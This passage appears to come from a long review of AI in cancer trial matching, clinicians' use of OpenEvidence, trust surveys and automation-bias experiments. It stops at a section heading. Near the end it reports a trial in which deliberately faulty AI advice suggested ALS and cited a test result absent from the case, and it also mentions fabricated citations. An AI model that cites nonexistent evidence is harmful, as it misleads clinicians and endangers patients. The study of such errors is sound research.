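The analysis covered 27 cases. For 11 patients, the routine search found at least one trial that the board recommended, and adding TrialGPT 2.0 raised this number to 21. The board recommended no trials for the other six. Of the 54 trials it recommended, 37 came only from TrialGPT 2.0, nine only from the routine search, and eight from both.

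The increase from 11 to 21 is large, but a second list can only add options, so the number could not have fallen. A second human searcher would also have added some. In Erlangen, four doctors who screened the same patients mostly missed different people, and together they missed almost nobody. The Illinois study had no comparison group with an extra human reviewer, so we can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of searching twice. Routine reviewers may also search less thoroughly when they know that software is searching too. Even so, a second human reviewer would be unlikely to add 37 recommendations to the original 17.

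Clinicians had to look at many suggestions to get these results. TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials, or between 12 and 13 per patient, and the board chose 45:

- suggestions per chosen trial = 339 / 45 = 7.5
- suggestions per chosen trial that the routine search had missed = 339 / 37 = 9.2

At one minute per suggestion, each case would take about 13 extra minutes. That is reasonable for a board that meets to discuss a few difficult cases, but an oncologist who sees 20 patients a day could not spare that much time for each one.

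The system did much worse in the live study than on past records. Clinicians recommended 13.3% of its suggestions in the live study, whereas on past cases they would have recommended an average of 83% of the trials on its short lists. It contributed a recommendation for 18 of the 27 live patients (67%), while 91% of past patients got at least one trial that a clinician would have recommended. The definition of "recommended" probably explains much of the gap. Reviewers of past cases only had to judge a trial worth considering, while the live board had to put it on a final list. Most of the past cases also came from Pittsburgh, where the system chose from only 17 trials.

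Clinicians judged 12 of the 339 trials (3.5%) ineligible and labelled 282 (83.2%) eligible but not recommended. Sometimes the patient was too frail for an intensive treatment, or a standard or more precisely targeted drug was a better choice. In other cases, the evidence linking the biomarker to the drug was thin, or the board had a question about diagnosis but the trial offered treatment. A matcher that checked eligibility criteria perfectly would still have suggested most of the trials that clinicians rejected.

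### Three cases that TrialGPT 2.0 missed

In three of the Illinois cases, all the final recommendations came from the routine search. Fang and colleagues examined each one and found that TrialGPT 2.0 had applied the eligibility criteria too literally:

- The system excluded a patient from a trial for people who had not yet had treatment, because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Clinicians realized that the patient had received it when doctors mistook the lung tumours for the spread of a different cancer. The lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
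- Another patient's biomarker strongly matched a trial, but the protocol required the cancer to have grown on a particular drug with no other treatment afterwards. The patient had received something in between, so the system rejected the trial.
- The system ranked several biologically relevant trials low for a patient with poor general health and severe other illnesses, including advanced dementia.

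The first is a clear error, and avoiding it required knowing why a doctor had prescribed a drug, which a short summary might not explain. The other two are less clear. The board kept the trials as reasonable options to discuss, but the trial sites might have turned both patients away for the same reasons the software gave. The study did not follow the patients far enough to find out.

The second case resembles the Cleveland patient's. Many trials for resistant tumours specify which drug must have failed and what the patient may have taken since. If her oncologist gives her chemotherapy while they look for a trial, a matcher that applies these rules literally could start rejecting trials it would have listed a month earlier. A call to the trial site might clarify whether the rule is firm or whether another cohort would accept her.

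A better language model may not solve this problem. The main study used GPT-4.1, and Fang and colleagues report a similar overall pattern of performance with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they did not repeat the live study with either model.

Clinical reviewers also rated TrialGPT 2.0 from 1 to 5 on each of eight questionnaire items. They gave 104 ratings in total, which would mean 13 reviewers if everyone answered every item. Content safety had the highest average (4.92), and usability and overall satisfaction both averaged 4.54. Perceived efficiency (3.85) and decision confidence (3.92) had the lowest averages.

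The efficiency score is modest given the 55% cut in decision time on past cases, perhaps because that figure excluded the time users still spend reading the patient's notes. Waiting for the software can't be the reason, since it took an average of 21.7 seconds per case. Fang and colleagues suggest that perceived benefit may depend on users' role, workflow and familiarity with the system. The confidence score is also plausible, because a list of a dozen eligible trials, most of them unsuitable, doesn't make the choice easier.

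### A company study of 3,804 patients

In another large live study, Massive Bio tested its own platform, following 3,804 consecutive patients with metastatic or progressing cancer over 12 months. The company announced in April that the platform could match patients to trials four times faster than conventional methods (Massive Bio, 2026). CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), a favourable commentary, describes the design and results.

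Massive Bio's platform works somewhat like VERDICT, which separates reading from reasoning. Language models extract facts from the patient's record, and a knowledge graph of cancer concepts and eligibility rules determines whether those facts satisfy a trial's criteria. The records totaled 157,367 pages, some scanned or faxed, so this was a much more realistic test of reading than a 168-word summary.

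Two oncologists provided the answer key and agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.92). The platform's sensitivity and specificity were both about 84%, and its F1 score was 0.82. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 0.47 when it answered directly and 0.67 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 is an old model, so these scores are weak evidence of how current general-purpose models would do. CancerNetwork credits the fixed rules for much of the platform's advantage. However, the platform's score fell only to 0.79 when the researchers removed the knowledge graph and to 0.78 when they removed the division of work among several agents, so neither part alone explains much of the gap from GPT-4.

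The study's other main result is that oncologists confirmed 17,912 of 23,912 patient-trial pairs (75%), which is hard to reconcile with the F1 score. If those pairs were the test set, a program that called every pair eligible would have 75% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.86, which is higher than the platform's. The score therefore probably comes from a different set of pairs, or the oncologists used a looser standard to confirm matches than to write the answer key.

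The claim of fourfold speed also depends on a doubtful baseline. Median screening time was about 30 minutes per patient, including the clinician's check, compared with about 120 minutes for manual screening. CancerNetwork also gives 120 minutes as a general figure for manual screening and cites an earlier paper, so the company may not have timed manual review of these patients. Manual screening took much less time in other studies. The coordinator in San Antonio needed about 20 minutes per patient for one trial, and Parikh, Kolla and Beothy report 37.8 minutes in their randomized comparison of chart reviewers. The platform would save about a fifth of the time compared with that last figure.

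The breakdown of the platform's errors is more useful to a clinician. Problems with dates and sequences of events caused 32% of them, missing structured data 28%, ambiguous or negated wording 18%, faulty text recognition 12%, and mismatched medical terms 10%. For the Cleveland patient, the date of her last brain radiation could cause either of the two most common errors, because one letter might say "last spring" and another might not mention it.

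The F1 score differed by about seven points between white and Black patients, the largest gap between any groups but within the ten-point limit the researchers had set in advance. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to fragmented records and missing data. The platform flags incomplete information instead of guessing, so patients treated in several places may get fewer firm matches. According to Winship Cancer Institute, human reviewers' prescreening errors also fall disproportionately on underrepresented groups for the same reason.

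Keeping the rules up to date takes a curator about 20 hours and an oncologist four hours each month, and the platform sends about a quarter of cases for human review. A large company can take on this work more easily than a single clinic. The study did not measure enrolment or, as the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* points out, whether patients benefited.

### Smaller hospital studies and early deployments

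In *Enhancing Oncology Trial Recruitment with AI* (2025), Giuliani Schmitt, Taing and colleagues screened patients at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas for three open cancer trials from November 2024 to February 2025. Their pipeline retrieved passages from each patient's record, and GPT-4o judged whether the patient met five or six key criteria per trial. Research staff received a list of patients ranked by how likely they were to qualify, and a physician checked everyone on the list.

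For the typical criterion in the breast and prostate cancer trials, sensitivity and specificity were both 100%. In the head and neck cancer trial, median sensitivity was 98.2% but specificity was only 69.8%, so about three in ten patients who failed a criterion would have appeared to meet it. The samples were small, with medians of 27.5 to 45 patients per criterion, and the results are for single criteria, not whole trials. A physician checked only the ranked patients, so the study would not have counted eligible patients who were left off the list.

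In the first month, the team met weekly to review the system's mistakes and change its instructions. In one example, sensitivity rose from 75% to 86% and specificity from 85% to 100% within a month. A hospital that installs such a tool can therefore expect a period of poor results and hours of staff work on corrections. The final scores also partly reflect fitting the instructions to these three trials. Giuliani Schmitt and colleagues did not measure enrolment.

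In *A prospective pragmatic evaluation of automatic trial matching tools*, the French team of Gueguen, Olgiati and colleagues (2025) ran four publicly available tools, none of which they had built, on 157 consecutive patients at the molecular tumour board of Centre Léon Bérard, a cancer centre, over ten weeks in 2024. An earlier conference report, *Abstract 120P*, lists the tools as Klineo and ScreenAct from France, Trialing from Spain and DigitalECMT from the United Kingdom. Such tools match mostly on cancer type, genetic changes and location, so they use far less of the patient record than TrialGPT 2.0 or Massive Bio's platform does.

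The team checked every suggested trial by hand against the selection criteria and confirmed whether it was still recruiting. Most test sets don't include the recruitment check, although it matters a great deal to a patient deciding whether to travel. Gueguen and colleagues warn that wrong matches can lead to patients being approached too often and to disappointment. Researchers rarely measure this harm because a false match drops out of a study's results once a clinician rejects it, but a family using the tool at home may already have phoned the hospital.

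Some hospitals have started using trial-matching tools without waiting for enrolment studies. In January 2026, Mount Sinai in New York launched PRISM across its health system, according to MDLinx's *Inside the shift*. PRISM runs on OncoLLM, a language model trained for oncology, and reads clinical notes and pathology reports inside the hospital's record system. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a retrospective test in which PRISM and OncoLLM judged 63% of criteria correctly and cut costs 35-fold. TrialGPT scored 87.3% in 2024, but it read short, tidy patient summaries. The Mount Sinai launch could produce much better evidence than the retrospective test if the hospital records how many matched patients their doctors refer and how many enrol.

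### From a match to an enrolment

Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern, argues that companies are working on the wrong problem. In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), an article for ASCO AI in Oncology, he estimates that matching gets "about 20% of the way" to closing the gap between patients and trials. After the match, an oncologist has to find out which arms are still open, learn the protocol's rules on biopsies, gaps between treatments and screening dates, and work out whom to call. In community practice, nobody pays for these hours, and doctors' productivity targets depend on how many patients they see. Jiang concludes that even a perfect match can still fail to get a patient into a trial.

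The randomized trial of RECTIFIER is a good test of this argument, because it followed patients from screening to enrolment. The number who enrol is the product of three terms:

enrolled = patients screened × share found eligible × share of those who enrol

- AI-assisted: 2,242 × 20.4% × 7.6% = 35
- manual: 2,234 × 12.7% × 6.7% = 19

The share of patients found eligible was 1.6 times as high in the AI group, and enrolment rose by a slightly larger factor. Better matching was enough to nearly double enrolment without improvements to the later steps.

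But Jiang is right that most patients drop out after matching. More than 92% of the eligible patients in each group did not enrol. If RECTIFIER finds 92.3% of eligible patients, as it did in the earlier study, a perfect matcher would find only about 8% more. Raising the share of eligible patients who enrol from 7.6% to 15.2% would double enrolment again. So a hospital that still screens by hand has a lot to gain from matching software, but one that already has a good matcher would probably gain more by spending on the steps after matching.

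The heart failure trial also had staff whose job was to call patients about a single protocol. Jiang describes an oncologist who receives a match to an unfamiliar trial and has no such staff. RECTIFIER's gain in enrolment may be much smaller in that setting, because the oncologist would have to follow up extra matches within the same unpaid hours.

In Illinois, the 37 trials that only TrialGPT 2.0 found gave ten more patients at least one option. At the enrolment rate seen in the heart failure trial, fewer than one of those ten would enrol. The true share might be much higher, since people who reach a precision oncology tumour board often have few other treatments left and strong reasons to try a trial. If half enrolled, that would add five patients in six months. Fang and colleagues did not track contact, referral, consent or enrolment.

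Some patients are lost before they reach the problem Jiang describes. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, the 2024 interim report of Parikh and colleagues' study, says that 70% of patients with cancer who meet a trial's criteria are never offered the chance to take part. It attributes this to slow and inaccurate chart review, which better software could improve. Jiang would expect many of those patients to miss out even if their doctors had a correct list of trials, because somebody still has to investigate each trial. The 70% figure doesn't show how many patients miss out for each reason.

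Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston has the longest record linking matches to consent. Its software, MatchMiner, compares a tumour's molecular features and the patient's age and cancer type with trial criteria. In a five-year retrospective study, the team found 166 cases in which a patient consented to join a trial after the trial team or oncologist had viewed a possible match from MatchMiner. According to Clinical Research News' *Open-Source Platform Matches Cancer Patients to Precision Medicine Trials* (2022), these consents came 55 days earlier than 353 obtained without the platform. This was a 22% reduction, which implies waits of about 195 days with MatchMiner and 250 without it.

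The MatchMiner study was not randomized, so oncologists may have looked at matches mainly for patients who were already interested in a trial, and some of those patients would have consented just as quickly without the software. Still, 55 days could matter a lot to the Cleveland patient, because her tumour is growing and she could become too ill to qualify while her oncologist is still looking.

A six-month study that began in August 2026 is testing trial matching among the community doctors whom Jiang describes. SWOG, a US cancer research network, and Mednet, an online community for oncologists, are running the study with a tool called TrialMatch. An oncologist describes a case in plain language and gets a list of nearby trials that are enrolling. The tool also shows relevant trials to doctors reading Mednet's answers to clinical questions, even if they haven't searched for a trial. If the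 Cleveland oncologist looked up what to do after a MET inhibitor fails, a trial could appear beside the answer.

According to SWOG's *TrialMatch* (2026), about two-thirds of the oncologists on Mednet work at community sites. The researchers will study whether TrialMatch makes oncologists more aware of trials and more likely to refer patients. They will use surveys from before and after use, Mednet usage data, and data on enrolment in trials supported by the National Cancer Institute. SWOG mentions no comparison group, so a rise in enrolment could have other causes, such as the opening of a popular new trial. Oncologists who use TrialMatch still have to arrange the biopsy, the referral and the travel.

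## How many clinicians use these tools and for what

Trial matching is still mostly in pilot studies, but hundreds of thousands of American clinicians already use OpenEvidence, a medical answer engine, at work. On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of who these clinicians are and what they ask. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians typed into OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026.

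Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study with federal funding (Harvard Medical School, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*). Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence (Bihorac 2026, *When the answer will be there*). The journal is also tied to the company, because the JAMA Network licenses content from 13 journals to it (Fierce Healthcare, *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*). These ties would be a serious problem in a study of accuracy and matter less for a count of questions, though rapid growth is also the finding the company would most like to publicize.

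### How fast use grew

*950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that monthly active users of one product rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The average number of questions per active user rose over the same period from 18.0 to 39.5 a month, or about two per working day. About 90% of users returned from one month to the next, and those active in June 2026 made up 74% of everyone in the study.

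Multiplying the June figures gives about 27.8 million questions that month, which fits the company's own count of nearly 27 million consultations in April. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) takes the April count from an NBC News story.

The company's claims about physicians are harder to reconcile with the study. Its representatives told NBC that roughly 650,000 US physicians actively use the tool, but the study found only 556,200 who had used it at any time in two and a half years. If physicians made up the same share of June's active users as of all users (58.4%), about 411,000 used it that month. The company has also said that about 400,000 US physicians consult it daily, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* repeats the figure. For that to be true, nearly every physician who used it in June would have had to use it every day, including weekends.

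### Who asks the most

Physicians sent 172.1 million of the questions, or 63.5%, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were fewer but averaged 44.5 questions per active month, compared with 37.1 for physicians.

To compare groups of physicians, Patel and colleagues calculated a use ratio:

use ratio = group's share of use / group's share of the physician workforce

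A group with a ratio of 2 uses the product twice as much as its size would predict.

| Group | Use ratio |
|---|---|
| Within ten years of graduation | 2.54 |
| Oncology and haematology | 2.00 |
| Internal medicine | 1.88 |
| Residents and fellows (doctors in training) | 1.84 |
| Family medicine | 1.80 |
| Radiology | 0.24 |
| Orthopaedics | 0.24 |
| Ophthalmology | 0.23 |

Doctors in specialties that choose among many drugs use the tool heavily, while those who mostly operate or read images hardly use it. Patel and colleagues suspect that younger doctors are more comfortable with digital tools and that how doctors learn is changing.

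The data cover only the United States. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, so doctors in Germany and Austria can no longer use it.

### Treatment far more than diagnosis

Patel and colleagues used a large language model to sort questions by purpose. The published shares are based on 38.8 million questions, about one in seven of the total. Clinical decisions made up 51.9% of physicians' questions. Treatment and management made up 33.1%, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. Treatment and drug questions together made up 47.2%, more than three times the share for diagnosis.

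In *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?* (2026), Jeannot, who writes about medical AI for Swiss doctors, concludes that the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or dose is largely unknown. Doctors mostly use the tools for these choices, but most published tests concern diagnosis or exam questions. Jeannot's conclusion is slightly too strong, since the June blind comparisons used real clinical queries. However, those comparisons ranked OpenEvidence in opposite orders, and neither checked doses against a reference.

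The mix of uses was different on another medical reference tool. In KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026), the physician executive Neha Pathak describes an analysis of millions of AI sessions on the tool, which Pathak does not name. Roughly 40% of searches were for information about diagnoses and 18% were for an overview of a condition, followed by searches about treatment, medication and dosing.

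Clinicians may bring different questions to each product, but the categories probably differ too. A search for the name of a disease could count as diagnosis in one scheme and as background in another. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of a multi-step AI assistant, users categorized their own use in 90 diary entries and could tick more than one category. They ticked treatment advice 47 times and "disease details and differential diagnosis" 46 times, so a small change to the categories could have reversed the order. The one-third and one-in-seven figures are solid for OpenEvidence but shouldn't be generalized to all medical AI.

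### Questions outside the doctor's own field

The share of physicians who asked about topics outside their own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Jena, the study's corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that physicians are "often using it in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

Clinicians are least able to check answers outside their specialty. Suppose a cancer patient develops an irregular heartbeat, and her oncologist asks an AI tool which blood thinner is safe with her cancer drug. The oncologist has prescribed the cancer drug for years and would probably notice a mistake about it, but might not notice a wrong dose of the blood thinner. Jeannot expects more automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong, on questions like this.

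Help is also most valuable on these same questions, as Bihorac points out. Without the tool, the oncologist might wait two days for a cardiologist to call back, or rely on memory. Whether the tool makes the patient safer depends on how often it is wrong and on what the doctor would otherwise have done, and the study measured neither.

The 88% for emergency medicine probably overstates the problem. Chest pain is classed under cardiology and stroke under neurology, but emergency physicians treat both every day. A topic label can't separate questions that are routine for the doctor from those that are new. The 35% for oncologists may be more worrying, because questions about the heart or kidneys fall outside most oncologists' daily work.

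### The editorial's warnings

Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross wrote an editorial to accompany the study, *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*. According to Jeannot, they first warn that a citation under an answer doesn't guarantee that the tool interpreted the paper correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

Some doctors treat the references as a guarantee. Ben Long, a physician in Corinth, Mississippi, who considers himself an AI sceptic, told The New York Times in 2026 that he was reassured because OpenEvidence bases its answers only on high-quality, peer-reviewed information. He began by asking factual questions and now regards the app as "a consultant, a thought partner". Peer-reviewed sources help, but they don't remove the problem the editorial describes.

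The second warning concerns young doctors, the heaviest users. Khera and colleagues ask whether ready-made summaries strengthen their learning or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning, and nobody knows yet. Bihorac suggests testing residents on the same problems without the tool at the start and end of their training, to see whether those who consult it before thinking a problem through fall behind. The study would be slow, and the residents would be using different software by the time it ended.

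### What a log of questions leaves out

The JAMA study tracked use only until the answer appeared, so it can't show whether the answers were right, whether they changed what doctors did, or whether patients benefited. The usage data would look the same whether one answer in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake or one in 100,000 did. For June's 27.8 million questions, the first rate would mean about 28,000 dangerous answers and the second would mean 278.

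The 90% return rate doesn't show whether the tool changed or improved care either. Clinicians keep using a tool that seems useful, and errors they never notice give them no reason to stop. Researchers would have to link questions to the orders that followed to find out whether answers changed care, and they would also need a comparison group without the tool to measure benefit.

### What clinicians say about trust

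Surveys usually ask about AI in general, so their figures on trust aren't specific to literature search. In April 2026 the clinical reference company epocrates published a survey of 519 clinicians, about seven in ten of whom used AI at work. Overall, 82% cited lack of trust as a problem. Among users it was 89%, which implies about 66% among non-users. Three in four named accuracy as a concern.

Among the users, 54% used AI for research or literature review and 57% for documentation. A doctor whose note-taking software invented a symptom would count the same as one whose search tool misread a trial. epocrates doesn't give the response rate or the exact question, and "a problem" might mean anything from mild caution to refusal to use the tools.

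Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors and sells AI tools, surveyed a larger group of 3,151 US physician members in 15 specialties. Some answered in March and April 2025 and others between November 2025 and January 2026. The share using AI for literature search rose from 22% to 35%, which made it the most common use. In the later group, 63% used AI at all, so more than half of those users searched the literature with it, much as in the epocrates survey.

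Doximity asked physicians for their "greatest barriers or concerns" and allowed multiple answers. Accuracy and reliability was the top concern in every specialty and age group, and 71% chose it. A doctor who uses AI every day and checks it carefully could also choose accuracy, so the 71% figure doesn't measure how many physicians distrust the tools. Doximity gives no response rate and cautions that its findings may not apply to physicians generally.

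Surveys from individual hospitals are smaller, but the number of clinicians invited is known. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) emailed an anonymous survey to all 70 hospitalists, the clinicians who care for inpatients, at one large academic hospital. Two-thirds of the respondents used AI although the hospital had no oversight of it, and they preferred a platform built for medicine. Most used it in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters, much less than the national totals suggest.

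In eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 83% of physicians used ChatGPT, 50% Gemini, 36% OpenEvidence and 32% the AI search in UpToDate. The ChatGPT figure may combine the public version with the one for clinicians. About 80% of clinicians were satisfied with the AI answers they received. The large JAMA study omits ChatGPT, the tool most doctors in this survey used.

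Satisfaction of 80% and distrust of 82% are compatible, since doctors may find most answers good and still worry about the rest. They may also rate AI's influence on them as small. eMarketer's *Doctors use search more than AI for drug information* reports a Bain & Company survey in which 57% of doctors used an AI tool at least occasionally for questions about drugs and treatments, but only 3% called AI very impactful in their treatment decisions, while 18% named search engines as influential.

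The low figure fits the earlier finding that OpenEvidence reinforced decisions more often than it changed them. The figure may also be wrong, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. Surveys can measure clinicians' use of these tools and their stated trust reasonably well, but not how much the tools actually influence their decisions.

### Whether anyone opens the sources

A doctor who distrusts a tool can still use it safely by checking the sources. The best measure of this checking would be how often clinicians click on a reference and how long they stay on the paper. The JAMA study's main results are counts of questions, not clicks. Bihorac says that evaluations of clinical AI rarely measure whether clinicians check sources, or whether they keep checking as their trust grows.

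ZoomRx, a market research company, asked blood and cancer specialists about AI tools in April 2026. In its *Query-to-Resolve*, 61% said they systematically cross-check AI output against other sources, and 39% said they do so selectively. Two-thirds of frequent users reported that AI errors had never harmed a clinical decision, but they could only count errors they had noticed, and specialists who check selectively will notice fewer.

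ZoomRx also tracks the websites that its panel visits, which gives a rough check on these statements. Between early 2025 and early 2026, medical AI platforms' share of visits grew by 686% and their share of time by 491%. The average visit lasted about 41 seconds, which is enough to type a question and read a short answer but not to open two papers and find the relevant table. Any checking must happen elsewhere, but visits to journals had shortened from 78.5 seconds to 41.5.

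ZoomRx says this is because doctors now go to journals to confirm what the AI has already summarized, but the data would look the same if doctors were reading less. Either way, 41 seconds on a journal's site is enough to confirm that a paper exists and read the end of its abstract, but it would not be enough to find the dose in the case report about the Cleveland patient's second mutation or learn whether the brain tumours shrank.

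Companies could publish better data on how people use their tools, as records from a tool for scientists show. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, an AI research assistant, including clicks from its search results to papers. In one Asta tool, 42.1% of users went back to a report they had already received, and in another, 50.5% did. These shares are a poor guide to clinical use because scientists writing a paper have more reason to reread a report than doctors between appointments.

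### Quick answers and deep research

Most of the evidence on use is about quick answers. The JAMA study's main results don't separate OpenEvidence's deep consult mode from its ordinary answers, and the surveys don't separate deep research from ordinary chat.

The 41-second average visit suggests that most use is for quick answers, since deep research runs take minutes. This inference is shaky because a doctor can start a run, close the page and return later to read the report, which tracking software might record as two short visits. The average can also hide a small group with long sessions. That group would include oncologists with unusual cases, and perhaps many of the users for whom a missed trial or misread case report matters most. OpenEvidence presumably records which mode each user chose, so it could publish the share of use in each mode without another survey.

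## Experiments on trust, reliance and time

Unlike a log of questions, an experiment can show whether doctors accept wrong answers, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Most experiments so far tested a general-purpose model or a diagnostic program on written cases. Few involved a tool that searches the literature, so the results apply to deep research agents only by analogy.

### Trust and reliance

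Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance means following the advice. A doctor can report little trust in AI and still copy a dose from it at the end of a long shift. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) therefore gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 written cases each and recorded both their trust in the AI's recommendations and whether they accepted them.

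Reliance is well placed when the doctor follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is automation bias, and rejecting correct advice loses the benefit of the tool. Suppose a doctor answers 100 questions with a tool that is right on 90 of them. Working alone, she would get 70% of those 90 right and 70% of the other 10. Suppose also that she always answers correctly when she rejects wrong advice and wrongly when she rejects correct advice.

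| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice | Right answers alone | Right answers with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct (90 questions) | 81 | 9 | 63 | 81 |
| Advice wrong (10 questions) | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The clinician's total rises from 70 to 83, so the tool would look like a success in a study that reported only the average. But on the ten questions where the tool is wrong, her right answers fall from seven to two, so at least five patients get worse advice than she would have given alone. If she followed every suggestion, her total would rise to 90, but she would get all ten of those questions wrong. Whether the higher total is worth it depends on what the ten errors do to the patients.

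An experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found this pattern in laypeople. Explanations written by a language model raised their diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points and the AI is right with probability p:

average change = 13p − 21(1 − p)

The average effect is positive when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the average gain is almost 10 points, which hides a 21-point loss in the 10% of cases where the AI is wrong.

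In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed suggestions from an AI agent. They corrected enough mistakes to improve their accuracy substantially overall, but they occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one. The suggestions were particularly helpful for rare diseases, where the doctors' own accuracy was lowest.

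Reliance can also be partial. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomized study in which critical-care physicians chose treatments from a two-dimensional grid. The researchers recorded whether each choice was one the AI had mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or neither, and compared these choices with those of physicians who had no AI. Counting only accepted suggestions would miss physicians who move their plans partway towards the advice.

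### Advice labelled as AI or as human

A randomized study of internal medicine faculty tested trust in the kind of advice a generalist requests from a specialist by keeping the advice the same and changing its supposed source. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the faculty rated the advice as highly when they believed it came from AI as when they believed it came from a human specialist, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate.

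In this study, the faculty's stated trust matched their reliance, and they showed no sign of prejudice against AI, which is good news if the advice was sound. But adopting AI and specialist advice equally doesn't show that they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Doctors who accept most specialist advice without checking it would accept most AI advice the same way. Accepting advice unchecked is safer with a human specialist, because doctors can phone her to ask how sure she is.

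A smaller study reached a similar result by hiding the source. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and o1, and to OpenEvidence, and rated the answers. They later rated answers without knowing whether each came from a model or a human. Across 100 answers, the median scores with and without blinding were similar (p = 0.90). The ratings measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and a high p-value in a study this small doesn't prove that knowing the source has no effect.

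Laypeople seem to react differently. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 people read identical medical advice labelled as coming from an AI, a human physician, or both. They were biased against the advice labelled as AI, even when a physician had supposedly supervised it. If the Cleveland patient learned that software had found her trial, she might therefore discount one that her oncologist would take seriously.

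Familiarity with the subject may affect doctors more than the label does. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote a plan for each case and then reviewed an AI's recommendations. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of the clinic cases, which were familiar to them, but in only 7.5% of the specialist cases. They therefore relied on the AI more when they were less able to check it, but the share of evidence-based recommendations in their specialist plans also doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%. With only nine doctors, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction fits the concern about the many OpenEvidence questions that fall outside a doctor's specialty.

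### Deliberately faulty advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in a 2025 trial in Lahore, Pakistan, by planting errors in an AI's suggestions. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. A random half received suggestions without errors, while the other half received clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

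*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, citing an electrical muscle test result that was not in the case. A physician who looked for the result would have found it missing. A fabricated citation similarly supports a claim with evidence that does not exist.

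The physicians given faulty advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. This 11.6-point difference probably understates the effect of a single error, because half of the suggestions in the faulty group were sound. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, physicians lost an average of about 23 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost an average of about 33 points on each faulty case.

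The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. It also had no group without AI, so the physicians given faulty advice may have done better or worse than they would have alone. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases is also unusual. Physicians who spot one bad error may become suspicious, so a tool that is wrong once in fifty cases might mislead them more often when it fails.

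A larger American study did have an unaided baseline. Bihorac reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 clinicians in 13 states assess cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

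Seeing patients' outcomes may not correct the error either. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian outlet Medical Insider, describes two online experiments by Viñas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors in total. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted each fictitious patient into a group supposedly more or less sensitive to the drug, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. Doctors often kept following the wrong classification even though the recoveries contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug did nothing. The Cleveland oncologist will see very few patients with a second MET mutation, so she would have even less chance of learning from their outcomes that a tool was wrong.

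In the experiment described by Columbia DBMI, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing rationale. The article attributes this to expertise, but the physicians in Lahore also had medical training, so expertise in general can't be the whole explanation. Differences in the cases or in how the errors looked may matter as much. As further evidence that explanations can mislead doctors, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

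### Good advice that doctors leave out

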